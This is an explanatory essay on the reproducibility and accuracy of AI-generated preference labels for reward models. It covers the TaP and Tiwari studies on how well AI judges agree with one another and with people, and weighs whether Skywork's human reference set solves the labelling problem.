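A team with the same open-weight model, prompt and settings can produce nearly the same labels again. Lv and colleagues released their rubric-writing model, and the judge that applied its rubrics was an open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Repeating their work would still take a lot of hardware, since they ran the judge on a cluster of 192 GPUs during training. Scoring by fixed rules is easier to repeat. A simple program scored 182 of the 1,331 pairs in the legal benchmark, for instance by deducting a point for each month by which a predicted prison sentence was wrong.

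Labels from a proprietary model are reproducible only while the company keeps the model available, as AlpacaFarm's retired annotators show. Skywork's AI annotators included GPT-4o, which OpenAI is also about to retire. During the project, the researchers replaced weaker open models and added several proprietary ones that search the web. Even if every model remained available, the search results would have changed.

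The company released the finished reward models, so anyone can download one and use it to score new responses. This reproduces the result of the process, but it doesn't show whether a second team starting over with new annotators would get similar labels.

### Repeatable labels can still be wrong

AI annotators also agree closely with each other. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), six language models and three PhD students compared 300 pairs of Chinese responses. Any two models agreed on about 90% to 96% of the pairs, while any two students agreed on 77% to 80%. The students could call a tie, which gave them more ways to disagree.

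If the models made independent mistakes, 93% agreement would mean that each was right about 96% of the time. But they matched individual students on only 74% to 90% of pairs. The students' own errors and tastes account for some of this gap, and the models may also have made the same mistakes. All six used the same prompt to score relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, which Jin and colleagues weighted equally. A student who cared mostly about correctness would sometimes disagree with all six models.

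The most consistent judge isn't always the most accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small open models scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people's average score | Average difference from people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | +23.0 points |
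| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | +9.5 points |

Llama was more consistent but less accurate. On mathematics questions, its scores had almost no relationship with people's. The nine people's scores had an unusually high average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so differences in taste can't explain the mismatch.

Both judges were small and already old when Tiwari published the test in September 2026, and they were judging answers from GPT-2, a much weaker model. The best current models would surely do better, but the test shows that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent even when its accuracy is poor.

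### Has the problem been solved or moved?

The argument that this approach solves the problem is that it needs few human labels and still produces strong reward models. In Skywork-Reward-V2, about 100,000 human-checked pairs guided the labelling of 26 million, and reward models trained on those pairs beat much larger ones. Lv and colleagues argue similarly that once experts have labelled a set of reports, a model trained on those labels can write rubrics for any number of new prompts. A small reference set is also easier to examine than millions of separate judgments, and critics can read a rubric and object to a particular criterion, which they can't do with a simple preference label.

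The opposing view is that the same disagreements now affect fewer but more important decisions. One is which model to use as the judge, since accuracy on the legal benchmark ranged from 55% for the smallest general-purpose model to 87% for Claude Opus 4.7. Another is who writes the rubric, because changing one weight can reverse a label. The most important may be who labels the reference set. Skywork's small group of annotators included some of the paper's researchers. If the group shared a bias that affected 5% of pairs, the pipeline could spread it to 1.3 million labels.

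The human reference set may also be less useful outside its own field. Skywork's main reward model agreed with people 81% of the time on the company's internal test, but chose the right response on 71% of the legal pairs. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, chose correctly on 75%. More than 95% of Skywork's data was in English and the legal tasks were in Chinese, so language probably explains part of the drop. A version built on a model with better Chinese reached 78%.

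The first view is convincing for questions with checkable answers, because people with search engines can establish what is correct and AI models can apply the same checks to far more pairs than people could. The second view is stronger for matters of taste, since nothing in the pipeline shows whether another group of annotators would have set the same standard.

A second team with access to the reference pairs could test this by having new annotators relabel 5,000 of them without seeing the AI-written guidelines. The relabeling would cost $500 to $3,500 at Skywork's own prices. The team could then train one reward model on the old labels and another on the new ones, and compare how the two models rank the responses in fresh pairs. None of these studies included such a test.
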